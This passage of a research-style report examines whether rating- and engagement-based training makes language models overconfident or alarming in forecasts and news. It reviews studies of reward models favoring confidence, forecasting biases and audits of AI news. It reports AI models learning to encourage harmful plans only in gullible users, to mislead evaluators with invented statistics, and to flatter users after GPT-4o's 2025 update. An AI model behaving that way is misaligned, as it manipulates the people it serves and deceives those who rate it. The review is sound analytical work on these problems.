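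Williams and colleagues got their most troubling result in a therapy scenario where they made only 2% of the users gullible enough to reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognize those users from their background information and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving nearly everyone else sensible advice. A model can't easily do this with paid annotators, because it usually has no information about the person who will rate its answer. A personalized news app, however, has plenty of information about its readers. If it gave the most anxious 2% a 40% chance of a crash and everyone else a 10% chance, the average forecast would be 10.6%, and an auditor who looked only at the average would probably approve it.

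## Whether human ratings teach models to sound too certain

Paid raters usually can't reward a model for frightening particular readers, but they may reward it for sounding sure. In RLHF, a reward model is trained on raters' choices, and the language model learns to write whatever the reward model scores highly. A rater can see at once how sure an answer sounds, but checking whether it is right takes longer, and for a forecast it may take a year.

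Human ratings can teach a model to sound too certain even if the raters are unbiased. If good answers usually sound more confident than bad ones, a reward model can predict the raters' choices fairly well by giving confident answers higher scores. Confidence stops being a useful predictor during training, because the language model can raise its score by sounding sure of everything.

### The same answer with a different confidence score

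In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested whether reward models favor answers that state high confidence. They used pairs of answers from RewardBench, a standard test in which one answer in each pair is better. They added a request for a confidence score from 0 to 10, then attached a random high score (7 to 10) or low score (0 to 3) to each answer. When two copies of an answer differed only in their confidence score, the reward models consistently rated the high-confidence copy higher, whether the answer was the better or the worse one in its pair. The reward models also chose the worse answer much more often when it had a high confidence score and the better answer had a low one.

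Leng and colleagues also compared two publicly available models before and after preference training. On multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, the models' confidence scores varied widely before the training but were mostly high afterward.

They then ran RLHF themselves on two small models, Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B. They describe the result as worse calibration, but their figures are mixed. They measured calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. When the models answered without writing out their reasoning, the error rose on five of six tests for Mistral but fell on four of six for Llama. On the everyday-knowledge questions, Llama's error fell from 20.8 percentage points to 17.3 because its accuracy rose from 71.8% to 76.4%. If the whole gap was overconfidence, Llama's average stated confidence still rose slightly, from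 about 92.6% to 93.7%.

Those training prompts didn't ask for confidence scores, so the reward model had little chance to reward high ones. In another run, the researchers added that request to a quarter of the single-turn prompts and left the reward model uncorrected. The resulting Llama model got 10.5% of a set of school maths problems right, with a calibration error of 89.5 points. Those two figures add up to 100, so the model must have given the maximum confidence score almost every time. This run is stronger evidence than the first that a reward model's bias can pass into the language model it trains.

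Leng and colleagues tried two corrections. The first retrains the reward model to reward high confidence on the better answer of a pair and low confidence on the worse one. The second removes the confidence score before the reward model scores the answer, then compares the reward with a running average. If an answer scores one point above average, a stated confidence of 90% adds 0.8 to its reward and a confidence of 10% subtracts 0.8. If it scores one point below average, the signs reverse.

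On the everyday-knowledge questions, these corrections cut Llama's calibration error to 12.1 and 4.6 points, with about 77% of answers right. Its scores on a general conversation test hardly changed. But the corrected models' confidence scores were no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. When one right and one wrong answer were picked at random, the right answer had the higher confidence about 56% of the time with the first correction and 58% with the second, compared with 58% after ordinary RLHF and 50% by chance. The improvement therefore came mostly from lower confidence overall. Both corrections also rely on human preferences to decide which answers are good, so they would encourage confidence in a wrong answer that raters liked.

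### Newer reward models

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found a similar bias in five reward models, including the top-ranked model on RewardBench 2. They put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before some answers. By their standard, a reward model may score a plain correct answer above a hedged correct one, but it should score both above any wrong answer. On average, the models scored the correct answer above a wrong one 22.6 percentage points less often when the correct answer was hedged. On school maths, the top-ranked model scored a hedged correct answer above a plain wrong one only 26.5% of the time.

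The bias ranged from 9.4 points for the oldest reward model to 30.6 for the smallest of the newer ones. One reward model was an exception on one set of general-knowledge questions, where it correctly scored hedged wrong answers above plain wrong ones 63% of the time.

Fein and colleagues found the pattern in a reward model's internal activity that distinguishes hedged answers from plain ones, and subtracting it removed most of the bias. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%, so a developer who knows about the problem can reduce it with little loss of accuracy. However, *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting one bias at a time redirects the pressure of training towards others. Fein and colleagues didn't train a language model with either the original or the corrected reward model, so their results don't show how much of the bias would reach users. They also used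 questions with checkable answers, whereas raters can't yet check a forecast when they see it.

Ratings from a language model instead of a person may teach models to sound less certain. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examined a set of answers to questions about images, rated by OpenAI's GPT-4V. Among pairs of similar length, the preferred answers contained 1.48 times as many hedges, such as "suggests" and "likely". The type of hedge may also matter. Gaertig and Simmons found that people marked advisers down for saying they were unsure, as in "I'm not entirely sure", but not for describing an event as uncertain, as in "a crash is unlikely". None of the reward model tests used an answer that was itself a probability, such as "about one in ten".

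### Other causes of overconfidence

Chat models are often overconfident, but human ratings are only one possible cause. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared six open models before and after developers tuned them to follow instructions. On a broad test of knowledge, tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points, but it also raised calibration error, the gap between confidence and accuracy, by 13.1. The tuned models were also 16 to 27 points more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as a user's, depending on the measure of confidence. The before-and-after comparison can't isolate the effect of ratings, because tuning usually combines several kinds of training.

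Some training makes models overconfident even without human ratings. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) found that rewarding models for verifiably correct answers to maths problems worsened their overconfidence. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points to tests that give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. On such a test, a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, so training for high scores will encourage guessing.

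Whatever the cause, readers can't rely on a model's tone to identify its mistakes. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of the wrong answers contained no hedge. Still, hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0% compared with 40.2%).

### What raters notice

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, studied the raters directly. They instructed several models to write either cautiously or authoritatively and hid the instructions from the raters. One group of raters scored overall quality, another looked for errors, and a third judged how assertive the answers sounded. To estimate the true error rates, the researchers themselves checked 300 examples for each type of error.

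Raters missed factual errors, and they missed more when answers sounded assertive. They also thought the cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, but the researchers found fewer, apparently because the cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims. This is good evidence that tone affects how people judge factual accuracy.

The evidence that tone raises overall ratings is weaker. Assertiveness and quality scores correlated at 0.68, but this may be because good answers sound more assertive. Hosking and colleagues also found that Llama 2, a model trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models whose answers got similar quality scores. They call this finding preliminary because the models differed in other ways.

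People can be right to rate a hedged answer lower. In an experiment on people working with an AI partner, *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) added hedges to exactly the messages that were wrong. Acceptance of these messages fell from 59% to 34%, while acceptance of correct messages barely changed, so the hedges helped people catch mistakes. But if a developer used acceptance as the reward, training would remove those hedges, because people accepted the wrong messages more often without them.

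Ratings from ordinary conversations give less reason to worry. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 29,347 answers that 1,396 people scored from 1 to 100. Up to four models answered each person's opening question, so the researchers could compare answers to the same question. They estimated how much the score changed when a feature of the text rose by one standard deviation, holding the other features and the model constant.

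| Feature of the answer | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Length | +5.56 |
| Lists and headings | +1.93 |
| Caution and caveat phrases | +0.05 |
| Refusals or "as an AI" disclaimers | −2.14 |

On average, caveats made almost no difference to the score, but they should have lowered it if raters strongly disliked all hedging. People also perceived longer answers as more factual, so a reward model trained on these ratings might favour a detailed explanation of a 10% risk over a bare "the crash is coming". It might equally favour a long, confident prediction of a crash that probably won't happen. Chen, Zheng and Zhu didn't measure how confident the answers sounded or whether they were correct, and the answers came from models of late 2023. Their results are evidence against a general dislike of caution, but they don't show that raters are indifferent to false certainty.

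### Learning to convince evaluators

A model might also learn to argue better for wrong answers. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained a small model to answer questions about long passages and defend its choices. In one version, the reward model was trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, where users choose between two models' answers. Evaluators then had three minutes to judge each answer. Training raised their approval by 9.4 percentage points but barely improved accuracy. On questions the model got wrong both before and after training, evaluators accepted 46.7% of its answers before training and 70.2% after.

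The trained model's arguments were more consistent, and it invented more convincing evidence, including statistics. A commentary tool that did the same could support a false crash forecast with a plausible history of crashes. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers instead, the model misled evaluators far less often.

However, the experiment may not represent ordinary RLHF. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) report major bugs that made the training unrealistic and easy to exploit. They corrected one of the experiments and found no evidence for the original claims. Another version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, describes this counter-evidence as "not comprehensive". Until somebody reruns all the experiments with the bugs fixed, the 70.2% figure is better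 evidence of what a faulty reward can do than of what human ratings usually do.

### The GPT-4o update

The best-known case of user feedback changing a deployed model is the April 2025 update to ChatGPT, which made its underlying model, GPT-4o, more flattering to users. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards used in training. It says these ratings are often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but they can favour agreeable answers. It also says ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations sometimes made the flattery worse.

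The model flattered people, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. To limit the damage, OpenAI first changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. It then restored the previous model, which took about 24 hours.

Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company had no test for flattery in its release process, and it let the favourable user tests outweigh those doubts. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces OpenAI's first statement, in which the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI later promised to add tests for flattery, to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, and to let some users try new models before launch.

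This account shows that rewarding approval can change a model's behaviour in ways its developer doesn't want. It doesn't show how much the thumbs-up data contributed, because OpenAI combined several changes. It also contains no measurements of confidence or forecasts. Paid raters and reward models can favour agreement too. When Fein and colleagues added a user's wrong suggestion to questions their five reward models otherwise got right, the models favoured the wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time.

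A tool's tendency to agree with users could make its forecasts more or less frightening. A worried investor who asks whether a crash is coming may get an answer that confirms the fear, while someone who has just bought shares may read that the market is safe.

### What certainty would do to a 10% forecast

Sounding more certain would not necessarily make the crash tool more alarming. Suppose training squares the odds in every forecast, so that a 60% chance (odds of 3 to 2) becomes 69% (9 to 4). A 10% chance of a crash (1 to 9) would then become about 1.2% (1 to 81), which is more certain but also more reassuring. The tool's average Brier score would worsen only from 0.090 to about 0.098, so an auditor would need many forecasts to notice the change.

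Sounding certain makes a forecast more alarming when the frightening outcome is already the likelier one, or when something else has led the tool to predict it. If a publisher picks the most frightening draft and then has a model polish it for raters, "a crash looks likely" could become "the crash is coming". But the evidence on ratings concerns the polishing, and most of it comes from questions about known facts. It gives some reason to expect overconfident forecasts from models trained on ratings, but not frightening ones unless the forecasts already lean that way.

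## Whether language models' forecasts lean towards fear or optimism

Several research teams have tested whether language models' forecasts lean consistently towards good or bad outcomes, and most report a lean towards good ones. Part of this optimism comes from how the teams asked their questions.

### Asking about success and failure separately

For *OptimismBench*, Cho and Koshiyama (2026) wrote 60 short scenarios about matters such as exams, new businesses and health habits, without stating any odds. They asked each model for the chance of success and, separately, for the chance of failure. The two answers should add up to 100%. Each scenario's score is the model's estimate of success minus the chance of success implied by its estimate of failure. They call a positive average optimism and a negative one pessimism.

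Fourteen of the 16 models scored as optimistic, from +4.2 points for Google's Gemini Pro 3.1 to +16.6 for GLM-4.7-flash, a small model from the Chinese company Zhipu. The other two, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (−5.1) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−7.7), scored as pessimistic.

The labels "optimistic" and "pessimistic" are misleading because the score is the sum of a model's estimates of success and failure, minus 100, so it rises when the model raises its estimate of failure. In Cho and Koshiyama's example, a model gives a startup a 70% chance of success and a 15% chance of failure, which scores −15 and counts as pessimistic. If the model raised the chance of failure to 45%, it would score +15 and count as optimistic.

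| | Chance of success | Chance of failure | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Startup example | 70% | 15% | −15 |
| Same example, failure tripled | 70% | 45% | +15 |
| A consistent and very hopeful model | 95% | 5% | 0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, average | 57.3% | 55.8% | +13.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, average | 43.4% | 48.9% | −7.7 |

Cho and Koshiyama acknowledge that GPT-5.4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, inflates both estimates and isn't really optimistic. Scaling the two averages to add up to 100% gives a 51% chance of success for GPT-5.4-mini and 47% for Sonnet. That puts the models about 4 points apart, although their scores differ by 21. The score measures inconsistency rather than error, and nobody can tell which model is closer to the truth because the scenarios are invented and have no outcomes.

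The most likely explanation is that most of these models overstate the chance of whatever outcome they are asked about. Suppose the crash tool did so by 5 points, and the true chance of a crash this year was 10%. It would give 15% if asked whether the market will crash, and 95% if asked whether the market will get through the year without a crash. Its score would be +10, the same as GPT-5.4's, but readers would get a forecast that was too frightening or too reassuring depending on how the question was worded. The inconsistency disappeared when a scenario included the odds, because every model repeated the figure.

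In tests on GPT-5.4 and Sonnet, adding one sentence of good news to a scenario, such as that a startup's founder had ten years of industry experience, raised estimates by 13 to 15 points. A sentence of bad news lowered them by 7 to 10. Some movement is reasonable, since experience probably helps. But a publisher could make a forecast noticeably more pessimistic by choosing which true sentence to include, and a system tuned on clicks could learn to do the same.

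### Before and after post-training

Cho and Koshiyama also compared 11 models before and after post-training, the further training that turns a language model into a chat assistant. Scores rose by 15.2 to 40.9 points for all four models in Meta's Llama family and fell by 5.6 to 16.2 points for all five in Alibaba's Qwen family. Both versions of each model share a design and original training text, so post-training probably caused the changes. The Llama figures are less certain because two of those models gave usable answers only about 60% of the time before post-training.

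In the smallest Llama model, the estimates of success and failure added up to about 66% before post-training and 107% afterwards. The increase could come from higher estimates of success, failure or both. Post-training can clearly alter how a model answers questions about probability, but the score alone doesn't show whether it made Llama more hopeful or Qwen more fearful.

### Optimism about share prices

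Stock forecasts make a better test, because researchers can compare them with what happened. In *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, Chen, Green and colleagues (2024) found that ChatGPT's central forecasts were higher than both past returns and the returns that followed. But when they asked for a range that should contain the return 80% of the time, the model was too pessimistic about extreme results.

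ChatGPT also predicted that recent performance would continue, although stock returns tend to reverse over short periods. *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* (2026) found the same pattern in a model given only a stock's monthly returns, without names or dates. When a stock's return was 10 points higher in the latest month, the model's forecast for the next month was about 4 points higher. A market tool built on such a model would tend to encourage greed after a rally and fear after a fall, even if nobody had tuned it for engagement.

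Chen, Didisheim and colleagues (2026), in *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM*, asked a small Google model, Gemma-2-9B, whether each of 2.1 million Reuters news alerts was good or bad for a company's share price. It called 67.6% of them good. Most of the news may have been good, so this doesn't prove the model was optimistic. The researchers therefore turned down a pattern in the model's internal activity associated with positive sentiment, and the proportion of alerts it called good fell to 58.4%.

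They then simulated buying the stocks with good news and betting against those with bad news. The strategy's Sharpe ratio, which measures return relative to risk, rose from 4.24 to 4.51. This suggests that the original model was somewhat too optimistic, but the gain is only about 6%. The researchers link the optimism to post-training based on earlier work, and they did not test a version of Gemma without post-training.

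Telling the model to be less optimistic led it to label at most 0.2% of the alerts good, and the strategy lost much of its value. A publisher who tried to correct an optimistic tool this way could end up with one that labeled nearly all news bad.

Kabalisa (2026), in *SenseAI*, reports instead that models soften their judgments. OpenAI models labelled 1,439 news items about US companies on a scale from bullish (good for the share price) to bearish (bad for it), and rated 61.3% slightly bullish but only 2.2% bullish. Kabalisa attributes this to the models being too sensitive to qualifiers, for example by rating "strong revenues despite market conditions" as only slightly bullish.

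The softening appears only on the bullish side, however. The models labelled 4.8% of the items bearish and 2.2% slightly bearish, so they used the stronger label more often for bad news, perhaps because the bad news was worse. One reviewer checked all the labels and changed about half, nearly always by one step. Kabalisa is also offering the dataset for sale, and none of the six findings compares the labels with the share prices recorded four hours later. The data are therefore weak evidence of optimism, but they also give no sign that the models exaggerated gains.

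### What happens to fear in a summary

A language model can change the tone of news without making a forecast. *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (Kong, Lee and colleagues, 2026) warns that models' summaries tend to make neutral or negative text more positive, which could hide early signs that a company is in trouble. The paper cites *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025), but that study gives the claim little support.

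Alessa and colleagues had four models, all small or old, summarize 1,000 interviews from NPR and CNN. Overall, shifts towards the positive outnumbered shifts towards the negative by 1 to 7 percentage points, depending on the model. But neutral interviews more often became negative (7.3% to 8.6% of summaries) than positive (2.0% to 2.9%). Between 8.9% and 13.1% of summaries turned a negative interview neutral. With product reviews, the most common change was from positive to neutral.

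Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) ran a newer and much larger study of tools that people actually use, *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*. They collected 41,331 summaries of political news from three web browsers and measured how often a summary toned down an emotion in the article and how often it introduced a new one.

| Emotion | Toned down, where the article had it | Introduced, where the article lacked it |
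|---|---|---|
| Anger | 56.1% | 2.3% |
| Negativity in general | 34.8% | 8.8% |
| Fear | 21.2% | 11.7% |

Summaries were less fearful than the articles overall, but they dropped fear less often than any other emotion and added it more often. At these rates, if fewer than about 36% of a site's articles expressed fear, more of its summaries would add fear than drop it. This threshold is rough because the automatic labels for fear matched human judgments only 74% of the time, and labelling errors can look like added or dropped fear.

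The browsers also made 78.0% of the most engaging articles less engaging and removed nearly all the clickbait. A tool tuned to hold readers' attention probably wouldn't do that, although a short summary inevitably loses some of a story's vivid detail. Earlier comparisons of whole articles also found AI writing more restrained. *Contrasting Linguistic Patterns in Human and LLM-Generated News Text* (2023) found more fear and disgust in human news than in news written by models. *Linguistic Characteristics of AI-Generated Text* (2025), a survey, found that AI text is consistently more neutral than human text, but that results are mixed on whether it is more positive.

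Retelling experiments give more reason to expect alarming forecasts. In these, one person reads a story and retells it, the next person retells that version, and so on. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, a review of this research, reports that people pass on negative information more readily than positive. Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023) replaced the people with a language model. According to *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024), the model showed similar biases, including one involving threats. The model had no audience to please, so it probably learned these biases from human writing.

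However, *Humans create more novelty than ChatGPT when asked to retell a story* found that emotion stayed stable in ChatGPT's retellings, as judged by human raters. Both results could be right, because Acerbi and Stubbersfield counted which details of the original survived, while the later study also took account of new material. A model might keep the threatening details and add enough cheerful ones to leave the overall mood unchanged. A market summary like this could keep a warning about a bank, drop the reasons to doubt it, and still sound calm.

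### Expecting too much to happen

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) found another lean by putting 568 Metaculus questions with known answers to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. On average, their probabilities for "yes" were too high by 11.8, 7.1 and 14.0 points respectively. This fits the explanation that models overestimate the probability of whatever outcome a question names. A "yes" can be good or bad news, but it often means that something happened rather than nothing, so these models would tend to predict more events than actually occur.

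Reading the news can make models overestimate the chance of events even more. *The Corroboration Illusion* (Lu and Zhang, 2026) tested two small models on 500 questions where only 15% of the events happened. The models' average forecasts were 33% and 42% without news, and 49% and 48% with recent articles. The articles made the first model slightly better at telling likely events from unlikely ones, but its Brier score worsened from 0.159 to 0.250. Giving every event a 15% chance would have scored 0.127. The best forecasting programs now come close to professionals on Metaculus, so they are unlikely to make errors this large, but a publisher's cheap model might well make them.

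Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, describe how news can mislead a model. Without news, one model correctly predicted that US tariffs on China would not exceed 150% by the end of June 2025, but it reversed its forecast when given headlines that such tariffs were "likely". Headlines about record highs also led a model to predict, wrongly, that the S&P 500 share index would be above 6,050 on a particular day. The tariff forecast would frighten many investors, while the share index forecast would encourage them to buy.

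These are individual cases, and Karkar and Chopra don't report how often rumours caused such errors. But all four models they tested answered more finance questions correctly with news than without, and GPT-4.1 improved from 40% to 68%. There were only 25 of these questions, so the size of the gain is uncertain, but withholding the news would be a poor way to prevent exaggeration.

Caution can also make a model overestimate the risk of a disaster, because a model that avoids extreme probabilities will put unlikely events too high and likely ones too low. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) compared models with prediction markets on events that did happen. Most of the models gave those events lower probabilities than the markets did, particularly when the markets were nearly certain. The comparison left out events that didn't happen, so it doesn't show whether the models rated those too high.

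Suppose training takes the square root of the odds in every forecast, instead of squaring them as in the earlier example. A 10% chance of a crash (odds of 1 to 9) would become 25% (1 to 3). Training a model to be more hesitant could therefore make its crash forecasts more alarming.

Forecasting confidence varies with the model and the prompt. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) found that models were usually overconfident, especially about events they rated as likely. But when the researchers asked for forecasts in narrative form, two Claude Sonnet models assigned a probability of about 50% to events that happened 80% of the time.

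### Training text or ratings?

The three models in Spiro's study tended to make the same mistakes. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Different companies built the models, but all three learned from much of the same text and went through similar training on human preferences. Either could explain why their errors were similar.

To find where the models' lean came from, Spiro compared it, topic by topic, with the lean in human forecasts made before ChatGPT launched in November 2022. The two had a correlation of 0.87. On technology, for example, both humans and models overestimated the chance of "yes" by about 25 points. People couldn't have copied these errors from ChatGPT, so Spiro concludes that the models inherited them from human writing.

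The evidence for that conclusion is weak. The comparison covers only five topics, and much of the match comes from technology, which has 16 questions from before the launch. Without technology, the correlation falls to about 0.55. Humans and models were also forecasting many of the same events. If unusually few technology events happened in those years, both would appear to overestimate how likely such events were, even if neither had learned from the other.

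Training text could also make models too optimistic. Kong and colleagues point out that companies that fail or disappear get less coverage than those that survive. A model trained mostly on text about survivors may underestimate how often companies fail, regardless of what raters later prefer.

These findings give little support to the claim that training on ratings makes models' forecasts more alarming. Cho and Koshiyama report that Llama and Qwen were both trained on preferences between answers, but their scores moved in opposite directions. They suggest that Qwen's rewards put more weight on truthfulness and Llama's on helpfulness, but they haven't tested this. The stock forecasts leaned mostly towards optimism, and the browsers toned fear down more often than they added it. When models overstated frightening events, they often overstated welcome ones too.

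None of these studies tested a model just before and just after it was trained on ratings, so that training could still be making forecasts somewhat more alarming while other influences hide the effect. A developer could test this with a few hundred questions whose outcomes are known, half about losses and half about gains. Each question would need two wordings, such as "Will the market crash this year?" and "Will the market get through the year without a crash?" If training on ratings makes forecasts more alarming, the implied chance of a crash should rise under both wordings. If it rises under the first and falls under the second, the model has only become more likely to agree with the question.

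## AI-written news and market commentary in use

Experiments show how rewarding engagement could change a model, but not what the operators of commercial tools reward. Outsiders can learn little about most of these tools beyond how their operators make money.

| Product and example | How the operator earns money | Signal it is known to use | What is unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broker's market digest: Robinhood's Cortex Digests | Subscriptions and customers' trades | Page views, to choose which stocks to cover | Whether reading or trading affects the wording |
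| News assistant: OpenAI's ChatGPT | Mainly subscriptions | Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, in 2025 | How much ratings now affect its answers about news |
| Article built on a chatbot's forecast: 24/7 Wall St. | Sponsored and affiliate links | None published | How editors choose chatbots, questions and headlines |
| AI-made video: war-news channels on YouTube | Probably a share of advertising revenue | None published | Whether the makers test scripts or titles |

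The American broker Robinhood includes its digests in a $5-a-month subscription. According to Robinhood's *Cortex Digests*, they summarize what may be affecting an asset's price or a customer's portfolio, and upcoming events that could matter. Most of this is explanation, which leaves less room for exaggerated forecasts than a price target does.

According to Robinhood's *Cortex Digests methodology*, the company chooses stocks for its digests mainly by how many people view their pages, though it covers every cryptocurrency its customers can trade. If customers tend to look up stocks that have just risen or fallen sharply, the digests will cover those stocks more than quiet ones, even if every summary is accurate.

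Robinhood seems to have different goals for the wording of its digests. In *AWS re:Invent 2025*, a talk transcribed by Kazuya, two of its engineers say they want digests to be objective, balanced and compliant with financial rules. They evaluate their systems with a language model as judge, supplemented by human feedback. Those goals would discourage exaggeration, but a conference talk isn't a full record of what a company tests.

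Robinhood also has a reason to want customers to trade, since trades brought in $867 million of its $1.424 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to 钛媒体's *Robinhood Q3营收同比增长12%，加密货币交易收入暴跌55%* (2026), a Chinese report on its results. Fear and greed can both make people trade, but greed may bring in more revenue in cryptocurrency. Robinhood's revenue from cryptocurrency trades fell from $268 million to $120 million in a year when prices dropped sharply, though this is weak evidence because lower prices also make each trade smaller. Axios' *Robinhood bets on the future of retail investing* (2025) describes the company's related chat assistant, which can place orders as well as discuss ideas, so a customer could read a forecast and trade on it in the same conversation.

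Articles built on a chatbot's forecast are closer to the crash tool because they contain explicit predictions. For *Bitcoin Price Prediction* (Daodu, 2026), the finance site 24/7 Wall St. asked ChatGPT in March 2026, when Bitcoin cost about $73,500, what it would be worth on 31 December. ChatGPT gave a 50% chance to $98,000, 30% to $132,000 and 20% to $52,000. The article calls $98,000 the "conservative case", although that would be a 33% gain in nine months.

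Nobody can score this forecast if it is taken literally, because Bitcoin will almost certainly end the year at some other price. To make it scorable, ChatGPT would have had to give probabilities for price ranges, such as "below $60,000". To his credit, Daodu told readers that the conditions for reaching $98,000 weren't yet in place.

The article discloses that the site's owner may earn money when readers act through sponsor and affiliate links. A reader who expects Bitcoin to rise by a third seems more likely to open a trading account than one who expects a crash, so this kind of income may favour optimism. A site that earned money from every page view would have less reason to favour any particular emotion.

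DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026) describes a network of channels with signs of AI in their scripts, narration, pictures and thumbnails. At least one channel had left a chatbot's framing text in its video descriptions, which suggests that nobody read them before publication. Individual videos drew from a few hundred to millions of views. A maker could easily copy the most-viewed videos, but the view counts don't show whether anyone did, or whether those videos were more alarming than the others.

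Some finance videos also impersonate famous people. Berkshire Hathaway's *It's Not Me* (2025) warned that YouTube videos were using AI-generated images of Warren Buffett, then the investment company's chief executive, to present comments he had never made. A false forecast attributed to Buffett could mislead investors because they trust him, even if the wording is neither alarming nor confident.

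### What audits have measured

In mid-2025, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries checked how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news. The BBC led the audit, and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, coordinated it. The journalists evaluated more than 3,000 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context and whether they separated opinion from fact, according to the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. The audit's main percentages are based on 2,709 answers, according to Search Engine Journal's *AI Assistants Show Significant Issues In 45% Of News Answers*.

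MediaPost's *AI Assistants Provide Answers Full Of Errors, Study Says* reports on a study that found at least one significant problem in 45% of AI assistants' answers and some problem in 81%. The most common serious fault was poor sourcing, such as a missing or misleading citation, which affected 31% of answers. Major inaccuracies affected 20%. Google's Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing.

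These numbers are of little use for measuring alarm, because an answer that doubled the risk of a crash and one that halved it would both count as inaccurate. The toolkit that BBC/EBU published alongside the audit lists "over-confident tone" among the assistants' faults, so the journalists did encounter it, but the main results don't show how often it made a danger sound more certain. The audit also didn't compare assistants trained for engagement with otherwise identical ones.

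The results are also old by AI standards, and they cover only the free or consumer versions of the four assistants. The broadcasters had an interest in the outcome too. DW, one of the participants, states in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* that the EBU and its members are pressing regulators to enforce laws on information integrity and media pluralism. The journalists' judgments may still be right, but independent raters might have been more lenient about matters such as context.

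Research on investment sites comes closer to testing forecasts. In *Social Finance in the Age of AI*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied AI-written material from 2022 to 2024 on Seeking Alpha, which has editors, and on WallStreetBets, a Reddit forum known for risky bets. On Seeking Alpha, AI material was associated with prices that reflected information better. On WallStreetBets, people turned to AI when small investors were buying heavily. The AI posts drew more discussion and amplified "noise trading", or trading not based on useful information.

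*AI, Opinion Ecosystems, and Finance* (Hirshleifer, Peng and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the research, reports that stocks tended to have higher returns after AI articles about them on Seeking Alpha were more positive, so the articles' tone carried some useful information.

The contrast fits the idea that AI commentary is worse where attention matters more and editors matter less. But the two sites attract different people, and excitement about a stock could produce both the AI posts and the discussion. The WallStreetBets finding is about discussion and trading, so it doesn't show that posts with more replies contained worse forecasts.

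No published study appears to link an operator's engagement objective to the accuracy of its AI-written forecasts. Auditors have measured errors without knowing the operators' objectives, and operators haven't published comparisons of their forecasts with outcomes.

### Five forecasts for XRP

In February 2026, 24/7 Wall St. compared five forecasts for the cryptocurrency XRP, all with a deadline of 31 December. Thoelcke (2026) revisited them in *5 Forecasters Called XRP's 2026 Price* on 20 November, when XRP cost $0.954, down 48% since the start of the year. The article's table also includes the site's own forecast.

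| Forecaster | Forecast | Multiple of the November price |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, central range | $0.80 to $3.00 | 0.8 to 3.1 |
| 24/7 Wall St. | $3.00 to $5.00 | 3.1 to 5.2 |
| Geoffrey Kendrick, Standard Chartered bank | $8.00 | 8.4 |
| Perplexity, if momentum held | Up to $9.00 | 9.4 |
| Grok, under ideal conditions | Up to $10.00 | 10.5 |
| Claude, optimistic case | $4.00 to $14.00 | 4.2 to 14.7 |

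Only ChatGPT's range still contained the price. In February the site had called the bottom of that range too pessimistic, which Thoelcke acknowledges was a mistake. But this is weak evidence of ChatGPT's forecasting skill, because the top of its range was nearly four times the bottom.

The other chatbots' figures were optimistic scenarios rather than central forecasts. Grok said XRP could reach $10 under ideal conditions, which isn't strictly false because those conditions never arrived. But an article that reports the $10 figure without a probability may leave readers expecting far more than the evidence supports. For example, "could reach $10" would be true but misleading if XRP had only a 1% chance of reaching that price.

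This case involves greed rather than fear. Kendrick, a human analyst, also made an optimistic forecast, predicting $8. Thoelcke gives no readership figures and doesn't examine whether the February article affected the price, so it is unclear how many people the forecasts reached or whether anybody bought XRP because of them. Nothing in the record connects the forecasts to engagement tuning of the chatbots or the site.

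Other chatbot forecasts that year ranged from optimistic to pessimistic. Daodu (2026) reported in *AI XRP Price Prediction* that in June, after XRP had fallen 19% to its lowest price in over a year, ChatGPT predicted a rebound of 33% to 55% from about $1.14. By 20 November the price was about 16% lower, although it may have risen in between. Later in June, 14 AI models gave cautious and mostly pessimistic forecasts for Bitcoin, according to DWN's *14 AI Models (Claude, ChatGPT & Grok) Predict Bitcoin Price Outlook*.

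### False alarms about a factory and the stock market

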